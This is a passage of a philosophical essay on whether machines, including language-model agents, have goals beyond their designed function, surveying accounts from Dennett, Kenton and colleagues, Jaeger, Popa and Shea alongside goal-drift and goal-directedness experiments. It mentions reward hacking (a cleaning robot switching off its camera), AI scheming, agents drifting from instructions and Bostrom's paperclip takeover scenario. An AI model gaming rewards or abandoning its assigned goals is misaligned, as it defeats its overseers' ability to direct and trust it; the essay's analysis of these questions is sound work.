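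On the selection account, training gives a machine its function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to natural selection and concludes that the function of a particular configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) takes a similar approach, counting an outcome as a success if outcomes of that kind helped to establish the behaviour. In the first stage of a language model's training, that outcome is a correct prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word), so by this standard the junk-mail filter's function is to predict text.

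In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call next-token prediction a language model's proximate function and argue that later training on human preferences can add an ultimate one. In that training, people rank the model's answers, typically based partly on truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict their rankings and supplies the rewards. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the language model acquires the function of producing true statements.

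That conclusion seems too generous. An answer earned a high score if the second model predicted that people would prefer it, and people sometimes prefer a false answer that sounds right. Dennett discusses a similar problem with frogs, which will swallow a lead pellet tossed at them. If the signal from the frog's eye means that a fly is coming, the signal is mistaken. If it means only that something small and dark is moving, the signal is accurate and the mistake happens later, in the brain. We can't easily tell from the frog's evolutionary history which reading is correct if nearly every small dark moving thing around it was a fly. True answers and preferred answers also coincide when raters know their subject well, so the training record leaves the same doubt about which of the two the model was selected to produce.

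The model's causal role is to produce a label that the email program uses to file each message. In a chatbot, the same weights would have a different role, much as the coin checker did in Panama.

These standards can conflict over a single output. Suppose a fraudster sends a convincing imitation of a bank's message and the model labels it "not junk". The label is an error for the person who receives the message. It may still be correct as a prediction of text, if most people who saw the message would have written the same label. It also serves its function in the email program, which uses it to sort the message.

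A defender of the function argument can drop the claim that makers alone fix a machine's function. It might be enough that the function comes from makers, users and training together, since none of these is the machine itself. This revision is sensible, but it gives the machine several functions, and there is still a gap between each of them and what the machine does.

### Artifacts that are partly alive

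The defender also needs a way to tell machines from things that can have goals of their own, such as sheepdogs. But technology is making it harder to separate what people make from what occurs naturally. Baker argued this in a 2008 article, *The Shrinking Difference Between Artifacts and Natural Objects*, which Berkich quotes at length. She gives four examples:

- Digital organisms are computer programs that can mutate, reproduce and compete with one another.
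- Robo-rats are rats with implanted electrodes that direct their movements.
- Bacterial batteries use microbes that feed on sugar to produce electricity.
- Genetically engineered viruses infect and kill cancer cells but leave healthy cells alone.

Baker asks whether some newer technologies are artifacts or natural objects, and whether it matters. She expects the distinction to become steadily less clear. Older technology blurs it too. The anthropologist Dan Sperber gives the example of seedless grapes, which still serve the biological function of fruit, spreading the plant, even though they have no seeds. They do this by being good to eat, because people who like them propagate the vines.

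Baker wanted to show that artifacts are no less real than natural objects, and her examples do not by themselves show that a machine can have goals. The robo-rat comes closest to a counterexample. Its makers gave it the function of going where they steer it, and presumably it still gets hungry. But the defender can say, as with the sheepdog, that the hunger came from the animal. The defender cannot say this about any goals a digital organism might have, because its makers started with code rather than an animal.

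## What it takes for a machine to have a goal

Whether a digital organism has goals depends on what it takes to have one. By the definition used so far, even a thermostat has a goal. Other definitions are stricter, and they differ on whether a thermostat, a chess program or a language-model agent (a language model that can act, for instance by running code or sending email) has one.

### Feedback, prediction and representation

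In 1943 Wiener, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the engineer Julian Bigelow published an account of purpose based on feedback. They argued that a machine behaves purposefully if signals from its goal correct its course. A torpedo that homes in on a ship does this, but a clock does not, because its hands are not moving towards any final position. Somebody designed the clock for a purpose, which gives it a function, but on this account it has no goal.

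A thermostat easily meets the account's test for having a goal. So does a language-model agent that runs a program's tests, reads which ones failed and edits the code until they all pass. A chess program fits less well, because nothing on the board in mid-game measures the distance to checkmate and the program has to estimate it. The account also has difficulty with missing targets. A homing torpedo fired into an empty sea receives no signals from a ship, yet it seems natural to say that it is looking for one. Within a few years, the philosopher Richard Taylor opposed the account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, though he called the essay "highly original and provocative".

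On Dennett's account, a thing has certain goals if we can predict its behaviour by asking what it would sensibly do if it had those goals and certain beliefs. He calls this taking the intentional stance, and it requires no particular mechanism. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this as a minimal standard. A table fails because it does nothing. A pocket calculator fails because it doesn't keep seeking any particular state, so saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing to a description of how it works. A chess program passes, since we can sometimes understand its moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. Dung also thinks we can best predict a large language model by treating it as aiming at accurate text prediction. For an agent that a user has set to work, the user's task may be a better guess. A thermostat is a borderline case, because saying that it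 wants the room at 19 degrees predicts its behaviour well, but a description of its switch predicts it equally well and is hardly longer.

Other philosophers require more than successful prediction. They think that a system with a goal must represent some outcome, and that this representation must guide what it does. Dung describes a demanding version, in which the system works out which outcomes its actions would lead to and how valuable each one is, then picks the best action. Unlike a thermostat, a chess program meets this version if it looks ahead, scores the positions it could reach and chooses its move accordingly. A system that acts from habit, by contrast, has learned only which actions tend to have good results, as when a driver turns towards the office on a day off.

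Dung also cites the philosopher Fred Dretske's idea that a high degree of agency requires some learning, because a system with only built-in responses is still largely under its designer's control. The metal strip in an old thermostat bends with the temperature, but an engineer decided what the bending would switch on. Dretske's idea supports the function argument for machines that don't learn, but not for trained ones.

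Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts based on inner representations must separately require an agent to balance its goals in a fairly stable way. A person at a buffet, for example, wants both food and the respect of friends. Someone who favoured one goal at one moment and the other a moment later would keep undoing their own work, however cleverly they pursued each. Shea points out that the intentional stance includes this requirement automatically, because a system's goals can't help anyone predict its behaviour if it acts at cross purposes.

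A thermostat has only one goal, so it can't have conflicting ones. A chess program achieves unity by scoring everything it values, from captured pieces to king safety, on a single scale. A language-model agent has more to reconcile, since it has instructions from its developer and its user as well as tendencies left over from training. Shea treats unity as a matter of degree and notes that people often fall short of it too.

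Dung treats agency as a profile along five dimensions, each of which varies by degree. Applied to the three machines, the criteria give roughly this result:

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeks certain states in many situations | Barely | Yes | Yes, more or less reliably |
| Autonomy: starts acting by itself, and learns | Starts by itself, learns nothing | Waits for a move; may have learned from games | Waits for a task; has learned from training |
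| Efficacy: affects the world with no human in between | Yes | Only on the board | Yes, through its tools |
| Planning: has learned that some things are useful for later ones | No | Only if trained, not if programmed by hand | Yes |
| Intentionality: acts for reasons it can reflect on | No | No | Disputed |

The thermostat does better than the chess program on efficacy and worse on goal-directedness, so there may be no answer to which is more of an agent. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, reach a similar view using seven capacities. They see little reason to deny a low degree of agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and starts itself when dust builds up. They say the same of a sponge larva, which has no proper nervous system but can swim towards light and find a place on a reef to settle.

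Most of these criteria concern what a system does or contains, rather than its designed purpose. Autonomy is the exception, and it counts against the function argument because Dung calls a system highly autonomous only if it can develop goals its designer did not intentionally give it.

### Swapping the wires

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a formal test for agency. Under this test, an agent is a system that would adopt a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. This excludes things that produce a result by accident. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water fails the test, because it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider.

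Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials. The two figures change places, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left. It should also switch if the ice gets so bad that it usually slips to the side it didn't choose.

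Kenton and colleagues make this precise by pairing each variable, such as the mouse's choice, its position or whether it gets the cheese, with a "mechanism" that sets how the variable depends on the others. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks whether the mouse's rule for choosing changes in response. To separate goals from means, the experimenter also arranges things so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that position mattered only as a means. The mouse adapts to where the cheese is even if nothing further depends on getting it, so the cheese is the goal.

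Suppose a thermostat set to 19 degrees controls an electric heat pump, and an electrician swaps two wires so that the pump cools the room instead of warming it. The room is at 17 degrees. The thermostat's rule is to switch the pump on below 19, so it does, and the room falls to 16. That is still below 19, so the pump stays on and the room gets colder until the pump can cool it no further. The thermostat follows the same rule even though the effect of its action has reversed, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat by itself is not an agent.

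Kenton and colleagues reach a different verdict once they include the process that made the thermostat. Designers who knew that the pump cooled would have made the thermostat switch it on above 19, so the thermostat and its design process together adapt and count as an agent. They say the same about reinforcement learning. A trained policy with fixed weights will generally not adapt to such a change, but training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

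By this standard the pavement robot is probably not an agent by itself. If somebody crossed its steering, it would presumably turn towards the people it was supposed to avoid. If the steering had been crossed in the simulator too, training would have produced different weights. Those weights would have adapted to the score, and to what Wang and colleagues wanted only as far as the score captured it. This limits how much the result helps a defender of the function argument, even though it seems to tie the robot's goals to its origins.

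The result also doesn't apply to every machine. A heating controller that regularly tried the switch both ways and recorded which one warmed the room would soon correct itself after the electrician's visit. It would need no help from a designer, so it would pass the test alone. A language-model agent might pass too, even with fixed weights, if it can read a notice that two controls have changed places and then use them correctly. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on the same idea, defining "functional agency" as the ability to generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes.

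How many agents the test finds depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In one common reinforcement learning design, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor chooses the action with the best estimate. The test identifies both as agents, with the critic aiming at accurate estimates and the actor at a high estimate. If the experimenter leaves the critic out of the model, the test finds a single agent aiming at reward in the same machine. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. The same situation can be modelled with or without mechanisms, and the test finds an agent only when they are included.

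### Measuring goals in language models

Researchers who measure goal-directedness in language models usually start from a goal that they have given the model and ask how well it sticks to it. Poor results alone can't settle this, because the model may simply lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could have achieved:

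goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of choosing at random, and R* is the result the model would get by fully using its abilities. A model that builds a 17-centimetre tower scores 3/4 if random building gives 14 centimetres and full use of its abilities would give 18.

Everitt and colleagues estimated R* by testing each skill separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement was off by about a tenth of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors in that test to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured as carefully in the larger task.

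"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs per task for each number of blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. Urging a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below its ability.

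These models are all at least a year and a half old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that it tests only for the goal in the prompt. If developers had trained a model to keep its answers short, it could get a low score because it has that second goal, not because it pursues the first one weakly.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) measured whether agents keep a goal over time. Their agents ran a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while under pressure from news and stakeholder messages to cut emissions. The two aims required different stocks. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in stocks that fitted the instructions and 1 if all of it was in the others. Over 30 steps the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but all the newer models stayed at or very near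 0.

In a further test, newer models took over the fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps. Several that had been steady when they ran the fund from the beginning continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to profit.

In another version, the instructions were to minimise emissions for 32 steps and then go back to profit, and the newer models took more than ten steps to adjust after the change. Most of them recognised that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the fund's existing low-emission stocks. That is close to the self-undermining behaviour Shea describes.

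### One record of behaviour, several goals

When the newer models ran the fund from the start, an observer could not have told whether they were following their instructions or carrying on as before, because they would have bought the same stocks either way. This problem is general, and Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) illustrate it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse that walks to some cheese. The mouse may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and its walk doesn't show whether it would still come if it could only eat the cheese later. A mouse that wanders at random in a maze without cheese may still want some. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a chosen formal model fits the system.

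Knowing the goal isn't always enough to predict behaviour either. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and aims to help as many patients as possible. In the data, A helps 40% of patients and B helps 60%, so the AI recommends B. Then doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two inner models of the disease fit everything anyone has observed, including how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. They differ about the new patients:

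| Patients also taking the second drug | A helps | B helps | AI recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the AI has the first inner model | 20% | 80% | B |
| If the AI has the second | 80% | 40% | A |

An observer cannot tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a choice in advance. Roughly, this is easier when the new conditions were already common in the data.

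When a chess program loses its queen, it may have overlooked a threat, or it may be sacrificing the queen to win. An observer who knows the program's goal but not its beliefs can't tell which from the move alone. With language models, the goal and the beliefs are often both unknown. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes beliefs, desires and actions as three parts of one explanation, so an observer who sees only the actions is missing the other two.

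An experimenter can narrow down the candidate goals by creating a situation in which they lead to different actions. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to ask for low emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without its reasoning mode, consistently kept pursuing profit, although Claude usually switched when it reasoned first. So models that had behaved alike for 15 steps had been following different rules. The researchers note that the test doesn't show whether the models that kept pursuing profit missed the new instructions or noticed them and kept to the old goal.

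*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined such tests with a look inside the model. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a marked square on a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the square every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth having.

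They then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly and placed the model and its destination near their true positions. On the reconstructed grid, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best available. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a weak or different goal.

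This evidence is suggestive at best. The real grid predicted the model's moves slightly better than the reconstructed one did, and an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. When the researchers first tried to change the model's moves by altering its internal activity, they had no effect unless they altered every layer at once. They may have found information that the model contains but does not use to choose its moves.

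Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment will single out one goal from every possible description, since we can always add another detail to the description of the cheese. But some descriptions are still better than others. Moving the cheese shows whether the mouse was heading for the cheese or for the corner where it lay, and the result doesn't depend on who is watching. This result is enough to answer many practical questions about a machine.

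### When function and goal come apart

If a wire in a thermostat snaps and the boiler never comes on, the thermostat's function is still to keep the room warm, but it no longer steers towards any temperature. If an electrician swaps the wires, it makes a cold room colder, but it has no lower target temperature and would leave a warm room alone. In both cases the thermostat keeps its function but loses its goal. If instead its sensor reads five degrees too high, it still has a goal, but not the one set on the dial. With the dial at 19, it holds the room at 14, correcting for open windows and sunny afternoons as reliably as ever.

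Two machines with the same function can also have different goals when neither is faulty. Suppose two companies sell controllers for keeping a house warm. One regulates the air temperature in the hall, and the other regulates the water temperature in the radiators. In steady weather the owners notice no difference. But if somebody leaves the front door open in winter, the first controller runs the boiler harder to bring the air back to its setting, while the second keeps the water at the same temperature and the hall gets cold.

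*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) describes fifty populations of simulated creatures that evolved for 60,000 generations in a world where they had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Thirteen populations produced perfect players. In about half of these, parts of the tiny "brain" fed signals back to one another. In the rest, signals ran only one way, from sensors to motors. Both kinds of creature have the goal of catching small blocks in the thin sense. Albantakis argues that only a brain with feedback forms a unified whole, separate from its surroundings, for which a goal could mean something. This is closer to the thick sense of "want", but the argument relies on integrated information theory, a disputed account of what makes a system a single thing.

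The last case is a robot that nobody made. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by coincidence, into an exact copy of him. Suppose that a storm in a scrapyard produces an exact copy of the pavement robot in the same way, including the weights and the destination in its memory. The copy rolls out of the gate, goes round the pedestrians and keeps heading for the same street corner. Nobody designed or trained it, so it has no function on any account based on designers or history. But it has a goal by the definition used here, and also by the feedback account and the intentional stance.

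Under Kenton and colleagues' test, the original robot counted as part of an agent because training would have produced different weights if its steering had worked differently. The storm would have produced the same weights however the steering worked, so the copy is more like the rock in the pipe. But a copy of the controller that tries its switch both ways would still pass the test, because it adapts on its own.

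Those who tie goals to history reply that the copy only seems to have a goal. Millikan accepts that an accidental double of a person would have no beliefs or intentions, since nothing in it is there because of what earlier things of its kind did. By the same argument, the number in the robot copy's memory doesn't stand for a street corner, because no process put it there to do so. If the copy drove into a wall, it wouldn't have made a mistake, because there was nothing it was supposed to do. And if it can't make a mistake, the argument goes, it can't have a goal.

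The reply is convincing about functions and has some force about representation. It is weaker about goals in the thin sense, because it treats failing to do what one is supposed to do as the same as failing to reach what one steers towards. The copy can fail in the second way. If somebody blocks the pavement, it will look for a way round, and a pedestrian who wants to know where it is going should reason exactly as with the original. Defenders of the historical view could accept all this and keep the word "goal" for something richer, but they would then need another word for whatever is taking the copy to the corner. Some of them might also accept that the copy could acquire goals later, once it had learned something from its own experience, but its weights are fixed, so it might never do so.

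## Goals given by others and goals of one's own

The original robot heads for a street corner because a person entered it as the destination, and the robot copy from the scrapyard heads for the same corner although nobody chose it for the copy. A defender of the function argument can agree that both robots steer towards the corner but still hold that the original robot's goal belongs to the person who entered it. A machine can then have goals and even pursue them cleverly, but only goals that come from people, as Arthur Samuel held. This position is strong because its defender already accepts everything that an experiment on the machine's behaviour could show.

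### Borrowed meaning and borrowed goals

This position is modeled on a distinction between original and derived intentionality, which the philosopher John Searle used in his criticism of AI. Intentionality here means being about something, as a belief can be about Paris. The word "Paris" on a road sign is also about Paris, but it derives that meaning from the people who use the word. According to Searle, a belief needs nobody to interpret it.

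Dennett, who rejects the distinction, explains its appeal with the example of an encyclopedia. The book contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for their own use. If somebody loads the text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think there was a person at the other end. The computer is still a tool, and its only goal, answering correctly, is borrowed. A chess computer has somewhat freer goals, such as beating its opponent and hiding its plans, but one is tempted to call these borrowed too. Dennett considers this a persuasive theme rather than an argument.

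The sceptics Berkich describes think a robot's agency comes from its designer, much as a road sign's meaning comes from the people who read it.

But once a person has given the robot a goal, the goal no longer depends on that person, whereas a sign's meaning continues to depend on how people use words. If everyone agreed tomorrow to call Rome "Paris", a sign reading "Paris" would be about Rome, though nobody had repainted it. Changing where the robot is going requires a change in the robot or its surroundings. If the person who entered the destination forgets it, or decides that another corner would be better but doesn't tell the robot, the robot still drives to the first corner.

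*Artefacts*, a section of an online textbook on AI and philosophy, describes how Searle's followers extend the argument to computers designed and built by other computers. Even after many generations, they say, the latest machines would still be our artifacts in origin. The section's counterexample is a human being whom chemists synthesise from the same kinds of cells as ours. That person would presumably have pains, desires and purposes like anyone else's, so being an artifact can't rule out having goals of one's own.

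The textbook then looks for another difference between people and machines. Suppose a medical program asks about a patient's symptoms and the doctor using it asks why. The program can name the hypothesis it is testing, and then the higher goal that the hypothesis serves. Its explanations end with the goal of producing the answer the doctor requested, whereas the doctor might also want to ease suffering or might enjoy solving the puzzle. The textbook suggests that a machine without goals connected to satisfaction may have goals only in a rather weak sense. Having goals connected to satisfaction is close to the thick sense of "want".

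### Goals that only living things can have

The synthetic person is alive, and this is the difference that matters to the biologist and philosopher Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has goals of its own only if they arise from its own organisation.
2. Goals arise in this way only in a system that makes and maintains itself, and its basic goal is to go on existing.
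3. Algorithms do not make or maintain themselves. People supply their instructions, data, objectives and computers.
4. So an algorithm's goals always come from outside.

A living cell illustrates premise 2. Its metabolism makes proteins and the ingredients of membranes, which fold and fit together properly only in the right chemical surroundings. Those surroundings depend on a membrane that lets nutrients in and waste out, and the cell has to make that membrane too. These processes rely on one another and together keep producing the cell, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. So although a bacterium cannot think, it acts on its own behalf when it swims towards food, and nobody gave it the goal of staying alive.

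Engineers keep a computer's software and hardware as separate as they can, so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, by contrast, genes code for the enzymes that read and copy the genes, so the "software" helps make the "hardware" that runs it. A cell must also work constantly to stay alive, whereas people can store, erase and reload a program without affecting how well it runs. Jaeger concludes that an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

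Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes, and that some can choose between tasks or objectives without direct human intervention. Programmers can also simulate self-producing systems. But a machine with goals of its own would need a new kind of computer architecture, hardware not sharply separate from its software, and materials it could shape to its own specifications. Jaeger expects that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence (AGI), it will come out of a biology laboratory.

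The argument best explains why survival is an organism's own goal. It is less clear why an organism's other goals are also its own. Finishing a crossword does nothing to keep a person alive, and people sometimes risk their lives for a cause. Jaeger could answer that these goals belong to the person because they arise in a living body. But then a goal counts as one's own because of the kind of thing that has it, and the account of self-maintenance explains little about the goal itself.

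Even some who doubt that machines are agents reject the biological test. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that an agent is something that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether it scratches the couch, but not whether it sheds hair. It is not up to a Mars rover whether it explores. They require an agent's actions to reflect what it has experienced and learned as an individual. A single-celled organism seems to react just as others of its kind do, so they don't count it as an agent, though it is Jaeger's simplest example of one. They judged that the language models of 2024 were not yet agents, but their account allows for artificial agents because it requires neither life nor consciousness.

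Jaeger also infers that an unaligned AGI running free is extremely unlikely. A lack of intrinsic goals isn't enough to support this, and Jaeger gives the further reason that algorithms can affect the world only through their users or through hardware and interfaces that people provide. That is true, but once people have provided the interface, they may not be involved in each step, and a language-model agent can do a great deal before anybody looks at its work.

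Others hold a similar view of life but reach different conclusions about danger. Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, also argues that only living things have genuine desires. Living bodies use the random fluctuations of their parts to produce action, whereas a digital computer must filter such fluctuations out to protect its code. Kiefer thinks this makes machines less likely to become successful schemers, but says their lack of real motivation is a reason to expect reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for registering no mess might switch off its camera. Hossaini, in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, agrees that current systems pursue only goals that others assign to them. Hossaini thinks the more plausible and immediate threat is that digital systems will develop the kind of agency organisms have, which they could do without being highly intelligent.

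### Goals that belong to the designers

A defender can also base the argument on design and leave the nature of life aside. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, starts with a modest definition and argues in four steps:

1. A system has minimal agency if it is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself, according to some goal or norm.
2. Some AI systems can meet this definition.
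3. Their goals come from the people who research, design and approve them.
4. So the goals belong to those people, and an account of AI agency must include them.

Popa's main example is an app that monitors its users' mental health. It can learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance and then suggest a helpline. When the signs are unclear, it may overestimate the risk of self-harm. Popa argues that the software's workings alone can't explain this choice, which makes sense only because the designers wanted to encourage people to seek help. The app can set sub-goals, but they serve the designers' goal.

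According to Popa, animals differ from machines because no one else set their goals of survival and reproduction. If scientists made artificial organisms that could breed, those organisms would reproduce because it suited the research, perhaps by saving the scientists from having to make each generation from scratch.

Popa's main concern is who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. The designers' goals matter to that question, but they are less useful for predicting what a machine will do. In one of Popa's examples, a toy robot learns to run around the apartment and injures a child. Its makers meant it to entertain, and running around could be part of that, so Popa says that the robot may have acted in accordance with its intended goal but broken another norm, safety. The makers can use this to decide what to correct, but a parent can't use it to work out what the robot was steering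 towards. Given the same intended goal, it might have been the child's laughter, fast movement, or any loud noise, including the noise of a collision.

So premise 3 may be right about the standard by which people judge a machine. But someone worried about alignment doubts whether the designers' goal also guides the machine, and attributing that goal to the designers, as Popa's account does, can't settle the question.

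### Purposes from outside, for now

Nicholas Shea, the philosopher who argued that an agent must balance its goals in a fairly stable way, concedes more in the most recent defence, a paper on acting for a purpose of one's own published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026. In a summary of the paper, *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Shea (2026) says that AI agents and organisms both have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But in living things, purposes arise together with goal-directed behaviour in a way that is absent from current AI systems. Shea concludes that AI agents act for purposes imposed from outside, whereas organisms have purposes of their own.

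Unlike Jaeger, Shea doesn't tie this difference to biology. AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and Shea sees "tiny hints" of this already. But people can still choose to keep living things as the only source of purpose while AI systems become more and more powerful as tools.

Shea says that AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they start pursuing non-aligned goals. Makers would hardly impose a goal that conflicts with what they want, but such a goal could still come from outside the system without anyone having chosen it. For example, a badly designed score might train a system to pursue something its makers never intended. On this reading, a machine could have only external purposes and still have a goal beyond its designed function, so Shea's position doesn't support the function argument's conclusion.

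### The robot and the sleeper

Dennett's main reply to the idea of derived goals is a thought experiment. Someone wants to experience the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for more than four hundred years, and the sleeper can't rely on distant descendants to look after it. A fixed installation in a good location might work, unless someone decided to build a freeway there. So the sleeper builds a giant robot that carries the capsule and can move out of danger.

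The robot has to find energy, anticipate threats and make its own plans, because the sleeper will be unconscious throughout. Other people may have built similar robots, so it must also compete for supplies and judge when an alliance is worthwhile. Its ultimate goal is to preserve the sleeper, but it will set secondary goals for itself. Some of these may lead to projects that last a century, and some may be mistakes. Another robot might even persuade it to abandon its mission for a different one.

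If artifacts have only derived intentionality, this robot merely seems to plan and decide. Dennett points out that biologists can describe people in much the same way as the robot. Richard Dawkins described living bodies as survival machines for genes, which cannot act quickly or intelligently in their own interests. If the robot's goals are derived because it was designed to protect something else, then our goals derive from our genes. And people can learn to ignore the interests of their genes and find other things to live for, just as the robot can abandon the sleeper.

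In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalls being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it is uncontroversial. But a critic can accept the biology and still object to the comparison, because genes have no purposes for us to have borrowed. Popa similarly contrasts organisms, whose traits only look designed for a purpose, with AI systems, which people really do design for one.

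Dennett anticipates this objection and asks how real purposes could come from merely metaphorical ones. He answers that natural selection can favour a design for a reason even if nothing represents that reason. Hearts spread because they pump blood well, not because they beat rhythmically.

If a derived goal must come from somebody's purposes, the critic has the stronger argument here. But then whether a goal is one's own depends on whether there was a mind somewhere in its history. If we discovered that aliens had bred our ancestors for their own project, our love for our children would turn out not to be our own, though nothing about us had changed. And if a machine acquired a goal in training that nobody had intended, that goal would have a better claim to be the machine's own than the one its makers wanted, which is awkward for defenders of the function argument.

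Fred Dretske shared Searle's view of present-day computers, but he told Dennett that people could create an artifact that acquired original intentionality, though not one that had it at the moment of creation. At first, the survival robot's internal states would have only the functions its engineers had assigned to them. After it had learned from its surroundings for days or years, some of these states could have functions nobody had assigned.

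Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is acquiring its meaning, and the time afterwards, when it can be mistaken. It is unclear what would mark the end of learning. Dennett adds that natural selection is also a process of trial and error, so if learning can give an individual's states original functions, evolution should be able to do the same for a species. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll the other eggs out of the nest, though it has had no chance to learn why.

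A defender of the function argument would concede a lot by accepting Dretske's answer for trained systems. Dretske allowed that the survival robot could end up with original intentionality even though its engineers decided how it would learn. This weakens the possible objection that trained systems are different because their makers chose the data and the score.

### Changing a final goal

A goal from someone else might later become one's own. People can make a career their parents chose their own by thinking it over and deciding to continue. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work towards a given goal without supervision, but philosophers usually reserve the word for an agent that can choose its own goals. Totschnig (2020) argues in *Fully Autonomous AI* that a future general AI could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense.

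Totschnig's opponents are not people who think that machines have no goals. They include Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warn about AI because they expect its goals to last. Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument:

1. A rational agent judges every action by its final goal, the goal that all its others serve.
2. If the agent changed that goal, it would be less likely to achieve it.
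3. So a rational agent will never choose to change its final goal.

Bostrom imagines an AI with the final goal of making paper clips. It improves itself until it is far more capable than any human, keeps the same goal, and turns the whole universe into paper clips. An AI that really had the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal too, which is a reason for some hope.

One might reply that people change their final goals, and that this ability is a mark of intelligence. Totschnig admits that these objections are inconclusive. People may have no final goal to change, only a jumble of competing drives left by evolution. And calling the paper-clip maker stupid may just be judging it by human standards.

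Totschnig's first serious objection is that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. Once the AI has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it, it has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paper clip, and its answer will affect what it does. More precise wording can't fix the meaning permanently, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. If we received an instruction about phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, we would have to decide how to read it. We could take it literally, and then nobody could carry it out, or we could work out what the people who gave it would have wanted if they had known better. An AI could face the same choice about our instructions and act in ways we didn't expect, even though the words had stayed the same.

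The second objection is that a general AI would understand that a goal needs some value to justify it, and so would adopt only goals that seemed justified by values it recognised. Totschnig considers this argument incontrovertible, but it works only if an agent that finds no justification for its goal will stop pursuing it. People often carry on with things they consider pointless, and a goal in the thin sense can guide action without any justification. Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and Totschnig's argument doesn't rule that out. The objection about meaning is stronger because it requires only that the agent's view of the world will change as it learns.

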